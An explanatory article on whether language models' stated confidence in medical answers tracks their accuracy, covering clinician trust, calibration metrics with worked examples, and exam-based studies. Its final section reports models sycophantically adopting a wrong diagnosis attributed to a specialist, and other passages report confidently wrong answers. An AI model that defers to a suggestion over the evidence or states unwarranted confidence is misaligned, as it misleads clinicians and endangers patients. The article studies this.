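# Clinicians' trust in the confidence that language models state in decision support

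## Stated confidence, trust and clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations for decisions about patients. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this work. A clinician describes a patient in ordinary language, and the model generates a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses or a plan. The model can also state how sure it is, in words ("very likely") or as a number. Researchers call this self-reported, stated or verbalized confidence. Anyone who wants to show clinicians these confidence ratings has to find out whether they track how often the model is right, and what clinicians do when they see them.

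Suppose a 38-year-old woman who has had migraines since her teens comes to an emergency department with a headache that began abruptly two hours earlier. The physician types her history into a chatbot, which gives migraine as the most likely diagnosis and adds "90% confident". If the diagnosis is right, she can take her usual medicine and go home. If she is bleeding into the space around the brain, a delay of hours may kill her. The physician can accept the answer, open the references, call a neurologist or order a scan. The confidence rating looks like a reason to choose one of the quicker options.

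Whether a model's stated confidence is a good reason to accept its diagnosis depends on facts that the screen does not show. Even if diagnoses given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, one in ten of those patients has something else, and whether a physician can accept that risk depends on what the other conditions might be. Physicians normally keep a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and a single percentage for the top entry does not show how likely the others are. Models may be weak at producing this list. Succi, whose team tested models on clinical reasoning, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that they were often much better at a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad and uncertain differential.

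### How a model comes to state a confidence

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The same question can therefore get different answers. Jonathan Chen of Stanford Medicine told Ruprecht, in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, that asking the same question ten times will produce ten different answers.

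The model produces the "90%" by the same process, generating the tokens of a percentage as a continuation of text that now contains the history and the word "migraine". A thermometer's reading depends on a sensor in contact with the patient, and its maker can check the reading against a known temperature before selling it. By default, the model's percentage has no comparable measurement or check behind it. *ConfTuner* (2025), which proposes a way to train models to state confidence, notes that developers do not explicitly train them to do so, and that "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens rather than a numeric output. People also choose the form of the rating. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers showed each model its earlier answer and had it pick, without reasoning, one of ten phrases from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost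 certain" (90 to 100%).

The confidence that a language model states appears to carry some information about its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, asked whether a model computes its confidence only when the prompt requests a rating, or already while it answers. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. A signal that influenced the later rating was present at the first token after the answer, well before the model generated the rating. When the researchers copied the model's internal state at that token from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The signal also accounted for differences in ratings that the token probabilities did not explain, which suggests that the rating reflects some evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in addition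 to how fluently the model produced the text. The team tested three open models on trivia, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, not on patient histories, and all its members work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.

A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect a useful internal signal. The preprint *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not they are right. It also describes a possible reason from Miao and Ungar (2026), which is that the signals for calibration and for the stated rating lie in independent directions inside the model, so one can change without the other. The "90%" beside "migraine" may carry some information about the answer, but only a test of that model, with that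 prompt and on comparable patients, can show how much.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Most of the terms for describing clinicians' trust are older than language models. In *Trust in Automation*, which covers many kinds of automated systems, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance, particularly when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. That description fits chatbots well. Lee and See's terms "misuse" and "disuse" correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance in the table.

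| Term | Meaning | Example from the headache case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | The certainty a language model states in words or numbers about its own answer | The chatbot adds "90% confident" to "migraine" |
| Trust | A clinician's belief that the system's advice is dependable, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire | The physician agrees with the statement "this chatbot is dependable on headaches" |
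| Reliance | What the clinician does with the advice: follows it, changes it or rejects it | She treats for migraine and discharges the patient |
| Trust calibration | The match between a clinician's trust or reliance and the system's actual reliability, case by case and overall | She accepts the chatbot's answers on typical migraine and checks them on abrupt headaches, where it errs more often |
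| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice | She follows "migraine" and sends home a patient with a bleed |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice | The chatbot recommends an urgent scan, she dismisses it, and the patient has a bleed |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking | She reads "migraine, 90%" and skips the neurological examination |
| Source cue | Information about where advice comes from that says nothing about the case in hand | A medical journal's logo appears beside the answer |

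Trust and reliance can differ. A physician may rate a chatbot highly and still order a scan because the department's protocol requires one, so a questionnaire cannot replace a record of what she did. Over-reliance and automation bias also differ, though authors often conflate them. A clinician who follows wrong advice after a check that any colleague would have thought sufficient shows over-reliance without automation bias. Never checking is automation bias, but it does no visible harm until the system errs. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* instead uses "automation bias" for the inappropriate reliance itself, where users defer to a system despite contrary evidence, so a reader of trials has to check which sense the investigators meant.

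### Two matches that can fail separately

The word "calibration" is used for both a model's confidence and a clinician's trust. A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A clinician's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. A hypothetical example with numbers shows how different these are.

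Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It marks 50 of them "90%" and gets 45 of those right, and it marks the other 50 "60%" and gets 30 right, so its stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly. A physician who follows all 100 answers without looking at the ratings still accepts 25 errors, because she isn't using the ratings to decide which answers to rely on. Checking only the 50 answers marked "60%" would have given her a chance to catch 20 of those errors.

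If the model instead marks all 100 answers "90%" and gets the same 75 right, its average confidence is 15 points above its accuracy. It is overconfident, and its ratings no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. A physician who knows from her hospital's audit that the tool errs one time in four can disregard the rating and check every answer that would be dangerous if wrong. Her trust then matches the tool's overall reliability, even though the model's stated confidence does not. Checking takes her longer, however, because nothing on the screen shows which answers are doubtful.

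A hospital has to check the model's confidence ratings to know whether the tool deserves clinicians' trust, and it has to study clinicians separately to know whether they will use those ratings sensibly.

A small experiment suggests how hard it is for clinicians to judge when to trust a system's diagnosis. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports that ten physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan each judged whether to trust a diagnostic support system in 20 cases. They judged correctly in 61.5% of the 200 instances. They reached the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the instances where they judged correctly and in 20.8% of those where they did not. That gap does not prove that well-placed trust produces good diagnoses, since a physician who recognises the disease can easily tell that the system is right about it. Making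 these judgments did not raise overall diagnostic accuracy, which was 41.5% for the ten physicians and 46% for ten colleagues in a control group, a difference that chance could explain.

### How widely physicians use these tools

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of the 1,342 who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one of 17 listed AI applications into their practice, and another 9% were unsure which applications their practice offered. The AMA's headline figure of 81% combines the two groups, though its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, loosely describes it as the share of physicians who use AI in practice. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from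 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis, the use closest to the headache case, was at 17%, up from 12%. The figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI, and the AMA did not separate general chatbots from products made for medicine.

Smaller surveys of American hospital doctors report use by product, and OpenEvidence stands out. It is a chatbot for medical professionals that searches medical literature and composes an answer from what it finds (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*). In *Use of large language models by academic hospitalists*, Bressman, Auerbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 255 physicians who care for inpatients at eight institutions. Two-thirds had used a language model clinically, mostly for questions of diagnosis and management, but only half of these users did so frequently. In an earlier version of the abstract, 88.9% of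 users named OpenEvidence and 58.5% named ChatGPT. This ranking may be specific to the United States, because OpenEvidence markets itself only to professionals there. eMarketer's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, a market-research summary of a survey in seven countries, puts ChatGPT at 83% and OpenEvidence at 36%.

Searching the literature first changes the material a model uses to write its answer, but a percentage at the end would still be generated text. The search also gives physicians a cue about the answer's source. AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* describes an agreement that lets OpenEvidence draw on the full text of the JAMA journals. It is useful to know that an answer draws on a respected journal, but this does not show whether the model has interpreted this patient's headache correctly.

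In a Mayo Clinic survey, 79.5% of respondents agreed that language models' outputs are reliable, and only 55.3% said they always or often verified them (Borgonovo, Ebbert and colleagues, 2026, *Use of Large Language Models by Department of Medicine Clinicians*). Just 11.6% of the clinicians invited completed the survey, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

### How well physicians' own confidence tracks their accuracy

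Physicians weigh a model's stated confidence against their own, which also often fails to match accuracy. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies, of which 33 compared clinicians' confidence with their accuracy. The two frequently didn't match. Clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others, and experience did not reliably help. Case difficulty accounts for much of the mismatch. In a 2013 experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed 55.3% of easier written cases correctly and 5.8% of harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They requested fewer further tests when they were more confident.

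More recent evidence is somewhat more favorable to physicians. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, had 52 physicians in France decide whether each of 60 written headache cases needed urgent investigation. The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident on average. Their confidence was typically about 4 points higher on right decisions than on wrong ones, which is a small difference to act on. When asked at the end to estimate their total score, they guessed too low, so whether they seem overconfident depends partly on how they are asked. The most troubling result is that they were no less confident on cases with a single warning sign than on cases with none, although their median accuracy was 57.7% on the former and 86.5% on the latter. The woman in the opening example would be a single-sign case, since her only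 warning sign is the abrupt onset.

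## How to measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy

To test whether a model that says it is "90% confident" is right about 90% of the time, a tester gives it questions with known answers, asks it to rate its confidence in each answer, and compares the ratings with the share of answers that are right. The arithmetic takes minutes, but most mistakes happen earlier, in choosing the questions, wording the request and marking the answers. It is therefore wise to write those decisions down before looking at any results.

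### Choosing the questions

The questions should be similar in subject, difficulty and mix of diseases to those clinicians will ask the tool. Researchers often use exam questions because these come with an answer key. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) used 300 questions from a self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists. Of these, 138 came with images, but the models received only the text, so some of the errors may be due to the missing images.

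Patient records are closer to practice. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, turned the records of 660 hospital patients into short descriptions and asked two models how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. Expert physicians reviewed the charts to establish the true diagnoses. Sepsis was present in 43% of the patients and heart failure in 11%, and one model's calibration error (defined below) was 0.27 for sepsis but 0.59 for heart failure. A model that tends to give high probabilities will look better calibrated where the disease is common. A test set in which bleeds cause half the headaches could therefore be misleading about how well a chatbot would do in an emergency department where most headaches are harmless.

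Rewording existing questions adds less evidence than writing new ones. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, had GPT-4 rephrase each of 655 exam questions twice, for a total of 1,965. The three versions of a question test the same medical knowledge, so a model that misses one will probably miss the others. The sample size for judging how much chance affected the results is therefore closer to 655.

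### Asking for the rating

The rating depends on how the tester asks for it, so the request should match the finished product's as closely as possible.

One choice is the scale on which the model states its confidence. Naderi's team asked for a number from 0 to 10. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, compared several scales on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. When six models could give any whole number from 0 to 100, each used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Ratings from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better for every model. If the product states confidence in words, the tester has to convert them into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven phrases evenly from "very low" (0)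 to "very high" (1), so "high" counted as 0.83. A different conversion would produce a different calibration error from the same answers.

A model can rate its confidence when it answers or in reply to a follow-up question, and follow-up ratings can depend on whether the answer appears to come from the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models identical answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by an average of 18 percentage points when the models gave percentages and 27 when they chose phrases. A tester who pastes stored answers into a fresh chat and asks how likely they are to be right may therefore get lower ratings than clinicians will see.

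A tester can also ask for the model's confidence in every option, not just the chosen one. Omar and colleagues had the models divide 100% among each question's four options. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that calibration across all outcomes can matter for safety when a less likely outcome has severe consequences, such as a bleed in the woman with the sudden headache.

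Small changes of wording may matter less. In *Look It Up* (2025), two equivalent requests for a confidence score gave closely correlated ratings for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions (r = 0.84 to 0.88). However, the correlation would be the same even if one wording raised every rating by ten points, which would change the calibration. Repeating part of the test with a second wording and comparing the average ratings would reveal such a shift.

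Researchers should try out prompts on questions that they don't use for the final measurement. Naderi's team tested prompts on 60 questions from the following year's exam and chose the one that gave the most accurate answers. That prompt had the model imitate an expert, which the team acknowledges may have encouraged overconfidence.

### Recording and scoring the answers

Some answers will come without a usable confidence rating. Naderi and colleagues extracted 13,362 answers from 48 models but only 12,307 ratings. Some models did not give a rating when asked, and others, particularly those that reason at length first, reached their output limit before giving one. If models reason longest about hard questions, dropping the unrated answers removes many of the cases where a rating would be most useful.

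Dai and Wang found in a pilot that when the prompt did not require an integer, about 8% of replies gave a range such as "85–90" or a number that was not whole. The tester should decide in advance how to treat such replies, count refusals, missing answers and missing ratings separately, and report the accuracy of unrated answers. A tool that does not answer the hardest third of its cases may look well calibrated on the rest.

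Graders should not see the model's confidence ratings. A grader who sees "95%" beside a borderline diagnosis may be more likely to accept it, which would make high ratings look more accurate than they are. Multiple-choice answers leave little room for this bias, but free-text diagnoses need a written grading rule and preferably two clinicians who apply it independently.

### Analysing 100 answers

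Suppose a hospital has collected 100 rated answers, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 85% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 15 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |
| All answers (mean 88.5%) | 100 | 74 | 74% | 14.5 points |

The numbers are hypothetical but realistic: in the gastroenterology test, GPT-4o got 74% right with a mean confidence of 8.86 out of 10.

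A reliability diagram plots this table, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each group of answers. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Here the points lie at (95, 80), (85, 70) and (60, 50), all below the diagonal, which means overconfidence. Some authors swap the axes, so overconfident models appear above the line. When a group covers a band of ratings, Lane recommends placing its point at the group's mean confidence rather than the middle of the band.

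Four numbers summarise the results. In the formulas, *N* is the number of answers, *c* is the confidence stated for an answer (0.95 for 95%), and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong.

**Mean overconfidence** is average confidence minus average accuracy (a bar over a letter marks an average):

$$\text{Overconfidence} = \bar{c} - \bar{y} = 0.885 - 0.74 = 0.145$$

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, whatever its direction. The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, with similar ratings, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the number of answers *n* in the bin:

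$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| = 0.6(0.15) + 0.3(0.15) + 0.1(0.10) = 0.145$$

The two results are equal only because all three groups are overconfident. If 9 of the 10 answers rated 60% had been right, that group would have been underconfident by 30 points. Mean overconfidence would then have fallen to 0.105, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the ECE would have risen to 0.165.

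**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2 = 0.205$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer stated with 95% confidence adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 12 confident errors in the top group account for more than half of the sum.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

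$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The 74 right and 26 wrong answers form 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 777 pairs, the two tie in 790, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 357. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (777 + 395) / 1,924, or about 0.61. *TRIAGE*, a guide to reporting on clinical prediction models, explains that an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Transparency of reporting and methodological conduct*, a review of prediction models for shoulder replacement, classifies values from 0.51 to 0.69 as poor.

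Omar's team measured discrimination more simply, as the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers. In the example, these means are 89.8% and 84.8%, and a clinician would struggle to act on a difference of 5 percentage points.

### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Now suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but marks each one "74%". Because 74 of the 100 answers are right, mean overconfidence and ECE are both zero, and the single point on the reliability diagram sits on the diagonal. But every right answer has the same stated confidence as every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a simulation where a rating of 50% for every answer produced an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50.

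The difference matters in practice when a physician has time to check only 40 of the 100 answers. With the original ratings, she would check everything below 95% and find 14 of the 26 errors, leaving 12 among the 60 answers she doesn't check. With the constant "74%", she could only pick at random, and 40 random answers would contain about 10 errors. The original ratings are overconfident and only slightly informative, but they help her choose which answers to check first.

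The Brier score does not settle which model is better for her. The constant model scores 0.192, which beats the original's 0.205. Lane describes a way to split the score that explains this:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty} = 0.021 - 0.008 + 0.192$$

Reliability measures miscalibration and raises the Brier score, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the ratings sort answers into groups with different accuracy, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. The original model's overconfidence adds more to its score than its small resolution subtracts, while the constant model has zero for both terms. If someone relabelled the three ratings as 80%, 70% and 50%, reliability would fall to zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.184. The AUROC would stay at 0.61 because relabelling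 does not change the order of the answers.

The uncertainty term also affects what counts as a good score. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* points out that an uninformative model scores 0.25 only when the outcome occurs half the time. At 74% accuracy, that score is 0.192. Naderi and colleagues reported that five models had better-than-random Brier scores, apparently using a threshold of 0.25, but each would have scored better by always stating a confidence equal to its own accuracy.

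Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration either, and *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* warns that medical models often combine strong discrimination with poorly calibrated probabilities. A model that gives 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong has a perfect AUROC, but a physician who takes the 98% literally will accept every wrong answer. A test report therefore needs at least one measure of discrimination and one of calibration, along with the reliability diagram.

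### Too few wrong answers

The precision of the AUROC depends heavily on the size of the smaller group, usually the wrong answers. The example has only 26 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 0.49 to 0.73. Because this range includes 0.5, the hospital cannot rule out that the ratings are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.57 to 0.65.

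The evidence of overconfidence is stronger for the top group than for the group rated 60%. In the top group, 48 of 60 answers were right, which gives an interval for accuracy of roughly 68% to 88%, well below the stated 95%. In the group rated 60%, 5 of 10 were right, and the interval of 24% to 76% is too wide to tell whether the stated confidence was too high.

Small samples also push the ECE upward, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with samples of 200 and found that the standard calculation, with 15 equal-width bins, regularly showed substantial miscalibration. With 100 answers and the ratings in the worked example, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average. The measured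 0.145 is far above that, but a hospital that measures 0.05 on a sample this size has learned little about its model's calibration. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) advises against evaluating calibration on very small samples with any method, and found that many methods performed similarly on samples larger than 300.

Bootstrapping is a convenient way to get an interval for any of these measures. The tester draws answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. Doing this perhaps a thousand times shows how much the measure varies. If the test includes reworded versions of a question, the answers to all versions should be drawn or left out together.

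### Bins that change the result

Errors within a bin can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose a bin covers ratings from 80% to 100% and contains 50 answers rated 80% and 50 rated 100%. If 45 answers in each group are right, the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its gap is zero even though both ratings are off by 10 points. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation and sampling error as things an estimate of ECE has to account for.

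The choice of bins visibly changes the ECE in real data. For one set of GPT-5.2's answers, Dai and Wang obtained an ECE of 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. With 10 bins containing equal numbers of answers, they obtained 0.051. Two published ECEs are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers binned in the same way. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates. When a model uses only a few ratings, the simplest solution is to treat each common rating as its own bin, as in the worked example, and publish the counts so that readers can regroup them.

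### Exam questions and leaked answers

An exam question gives the model four or five options, one of which is right. A random guess succeeds a quarter or a fifth of the time, and the list may include a diagnosis that the model would never have proposed. In the emergency department, the model has no options to choose from. Without them, accuracy and confidence can both change, and not necessarily by the same amount, so calibration on an exam does not establish calibration on typed histories. Exams also count all errors the same, although, as Naderi's team note, a wrong answer in medicine can be partly correct.

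The model's training data may also have included the questions and their answers. Naderi's team chose an exam behind a paywall to reduce this risk but could not exclude it, and Omar's team reworded questions from a public dataset. Leakage makes high confidence ratings look more accurate than they would be on new questions. If the model had memorised 20 of the 48 right answers in the example's top group, it would have got only 28 of the other 40 questions right, or 70%. The gap between confidence and accuracy on new questions would then be 25 points instead of 15. Unpublished local cases and questions written after the model's training ended are safer.

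### Open-ended diagnoses with no single truth

When a chatbot lists possible diagnoses, the tester has to decide what the stated confidence refers to. "90%" might mean that the first diagnosis is correct, or that the correct diagnosis is somewhere on the list. The tester should specify one of these in the prompt and mark the answers accordingly, because a model can be well calibrated for the list but badly overconfident about the first diagnosis.

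Marking is also harder, because graders may reasonably disagree about whether the chatbot was right if it said migraine and the final diagnosis was migraine with aura. If 6 of the 12 errors rated 95% in the example were near misses of this kind, a lenient grader would raise the top group's accuracy from 80% to 90% and lower the ECE from 0.145 to 0.085, without any change in the model. Calculating the results under both a strict and a lenient rule shows how much they depend on the marking.

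Some patients never receive a firm diagnosis. Leaving them out makes the test easier than practice, because clinicians often want help with the cases that stay uncertain. Researchers can instead ask about particular conditions, as Gao and colleagues did, because a hospital can often establish whether a patient had a bleed even when it never learns what caused the headache. They can also have a panel of physicians judge which diagnoses were reasonable given the available information, but the test then compares the ratings with the panel's opinion rather than with what the patient had.

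### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to the model version tested and the way the tester accessed it. Naderi's team recorded the month they used each model and whether they used its website or its programming interface. In March and April 2024, Claude 3 Opus answered 70.4% of questions correctly through the programming interface, with a mean confidence of 8.54, and 65.7% through the website, with a mean confidence of 7.99. Chance could explain part of the difference, but a hospital should still test the product its clinicians will use.

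Suppliers can replace a model while keeping the product's name, or change the hidden instructions around it, so the record of a test should include the exact version, the date, the full prompt, the settings, and whether the tool could search the literature. The hospital can then repeat the test after an update, using questions it has kept private. It needs enough questions to distinguish a real decline from chance. With two separate samples, each containing 60 answers that the model gave with 95% confidence, chance alone could produce a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. Putting the same questions to both versions makes the comparison more sensitive, because the tester can count the answers that changed from right to wrong.

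## How accurate models' stated confidence is on medical questions

Researchers have tested models' stated confidence mostly on medical exam questions and found that it hardly differs between right and wrong answers. It is also usually too high, by an amount that depends on the model, the questions and how researchers ask for the rating. A few teams have tested conditions closer to practice, such as missing information or a colleague's mistaken suggestion, and found the ratings mostly less reliable.

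### Exam questions

Omar and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, psychiatry, pediatrics and general surgery. The more accurate models tended to state lower confidence, with a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence in its right answers. Qwen2-7B, a small model, got 46% right with a mean confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o got 74% right with a mean of 63%, so a hospital that chose between models by their stated confidence could easily pick the less accurate one.

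Each model's confidence ratings differed little between right and wrong answers. Averaged over the 12 models, confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The largest gap was 5.4 points, for GPT-4o, according to the abstract, but 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, according to the paper's table. Four models were slightly more confident when they were wrong, though chance could explain the difference for three of them. One of the four was Llama OpenBio, a model adapted for biomedicine, which got 59% right and stated about 78% confidence on both right and wrong answers.

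GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of its ratings, which was about 15 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, not far above chance (0.5). Naderi and colleagues calculated the AUROC directly in the gastroenterology test and got 0.604 for the same model.

None of the 48 models in that test reached an AUROC of 0.7. The highest was 0.626, for o1-mini, and the best Brier score was 0.157, for o1-preview. Both are OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. Their mean confidence was nearly the same, 9.20 and 9.15 out of 10, but o1-mini got 66% of the gastroenterology questions right and o1-preview 82%. The better Brier score of o1-preview therefore came from answering more questions correctly. Its AUROC was only 0.576, so its confidence ratings were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

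The other models showed the same pattern. Mean confidence ranged only from 8.0 to 9.6 out of 10, while accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%. Naderi's team also examined how the three best-calibrated and three worst-calibrated models handled harder questions, measuring difficulty by the share of human test takers who answered correctly. All six models were less accurate on harder questions, but their confidence stayed roughly the same.

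The two studies disagree about whether good models are overconfident. GPT-4o answered 74% of questions correctly in both, but it was overconfident by about 15 points when Naderi's team used a 0-to-10 scale and underconfident by 11 points when Omar's team had it divide 100% among the options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 74% in both, with a mean confidence of 86% in one and 70% in the other. The questions and prompts differed too, so the rating scale may not explain the whole reversal. With both methods, the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly, and this finding is more dependable.

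### Missing information

A physician's first message to a chatbot often leaves out information needed to answer it, which exam questions normally include. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the resulting uncertainty with 500 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

The researchers first added warnings to the questions. The strongest warning was that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-4o's mean confidence fell from 90.9% to 89.5%, and GPT-5's fell from 80.9% to 79.8%. The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but that interpretation is open to doubt because the questions were still complete and the models answered them about as accurately as before. GPT-5's confidence was already slightly below its accuracy, so a larger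 fall would have made its calibration worse.

In their second experiment, which is more worrying, the researchers replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in only 19% of cases and a wrong answer in the other 81%. GPT-4o chose it in 38%. GPT-5's mean confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-5's confidence ratings therefore gave some warning, but a clinician who saw "69%" beside an answer would not guess that every diagnosis or treatment on offer was wrong.

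However, removing an option left the patient's history in the question, so a model that recognised the disease could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. The accurate reply would have been "none of these".

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models under conditions closer to an incomplete patient history. They used GPT-4.1-mini to delete key details from exam questions and gave the models an extra option to abstain. They measured uncertainty from token probabilities, not stated confidence, but abstaining is also a way of stating doubt. Human reviewers judged abstention appropriate in 78% of a sample of the altered questions. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where reviewers thought it should.

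Reviewers agreed with 71% of the model's abstentions. Abstaining on questions picked at random would have done at least as well, because abstention was appropriate in 78% of the sample, so the result does not show, as the paper suggests, that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The sample may also have been very small, since the percentages are consistent with 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on 5 of those 38. In the full test, which covered many models, neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning made much difference to how often models abstained, and larger models were not consistently better at abstaining.

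A model that lacks an important detail could also ask for it. In the headache case, it could ask whether the pain reached its peak within a minute. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that Maximin Lange of King's College London and colleagues designed to make models seek context and express doubt. In tests on written cases, it raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Lange also recalled models that gave the same numeric confidence for patients outside the conditions they were validated under as for textbook cases, though the article offers no data on this.

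### Misleading suggestions in the prompt

Physicians often mention the diagnosis they suspect, and sometimes it is wrong. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested how this affects a model's diagnosis and its confidence. In March 2026, they gave ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 200 cases, half of them with images, and asked for the most likely diagnosis, without offering answer options, and a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model saw each case three times in separate sessions: once without a hint, once with a sentence saying the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and once with a sentence attributing that diagnosis to an oral and maxillofacial radiologist.

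| Prompt | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence on right minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 58.8% | 89.6% | 30.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Wrong hint | 47.8% | 78.0% | 30.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Wrong hint from a specialist | 35.5% | 76.7% | 41.2 points | −0.4 points |

Even without a hint, the models were overconfident by 31 points. A wrong hint reduced confidence and accuracy by similar amounts. Attributing the hint to a specialist cut accuracy by another 12 points but confidence by only 1. The small difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also disappeared.

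Gemini 3 was the most accurate model without a hint, at 65%, but the specialist's supposed opinion halved its accuracy to 32.5%, and it adopted the wrong diagnosis in 54% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 started lower but lost less accuracy, falling from 59.5% to 44%.

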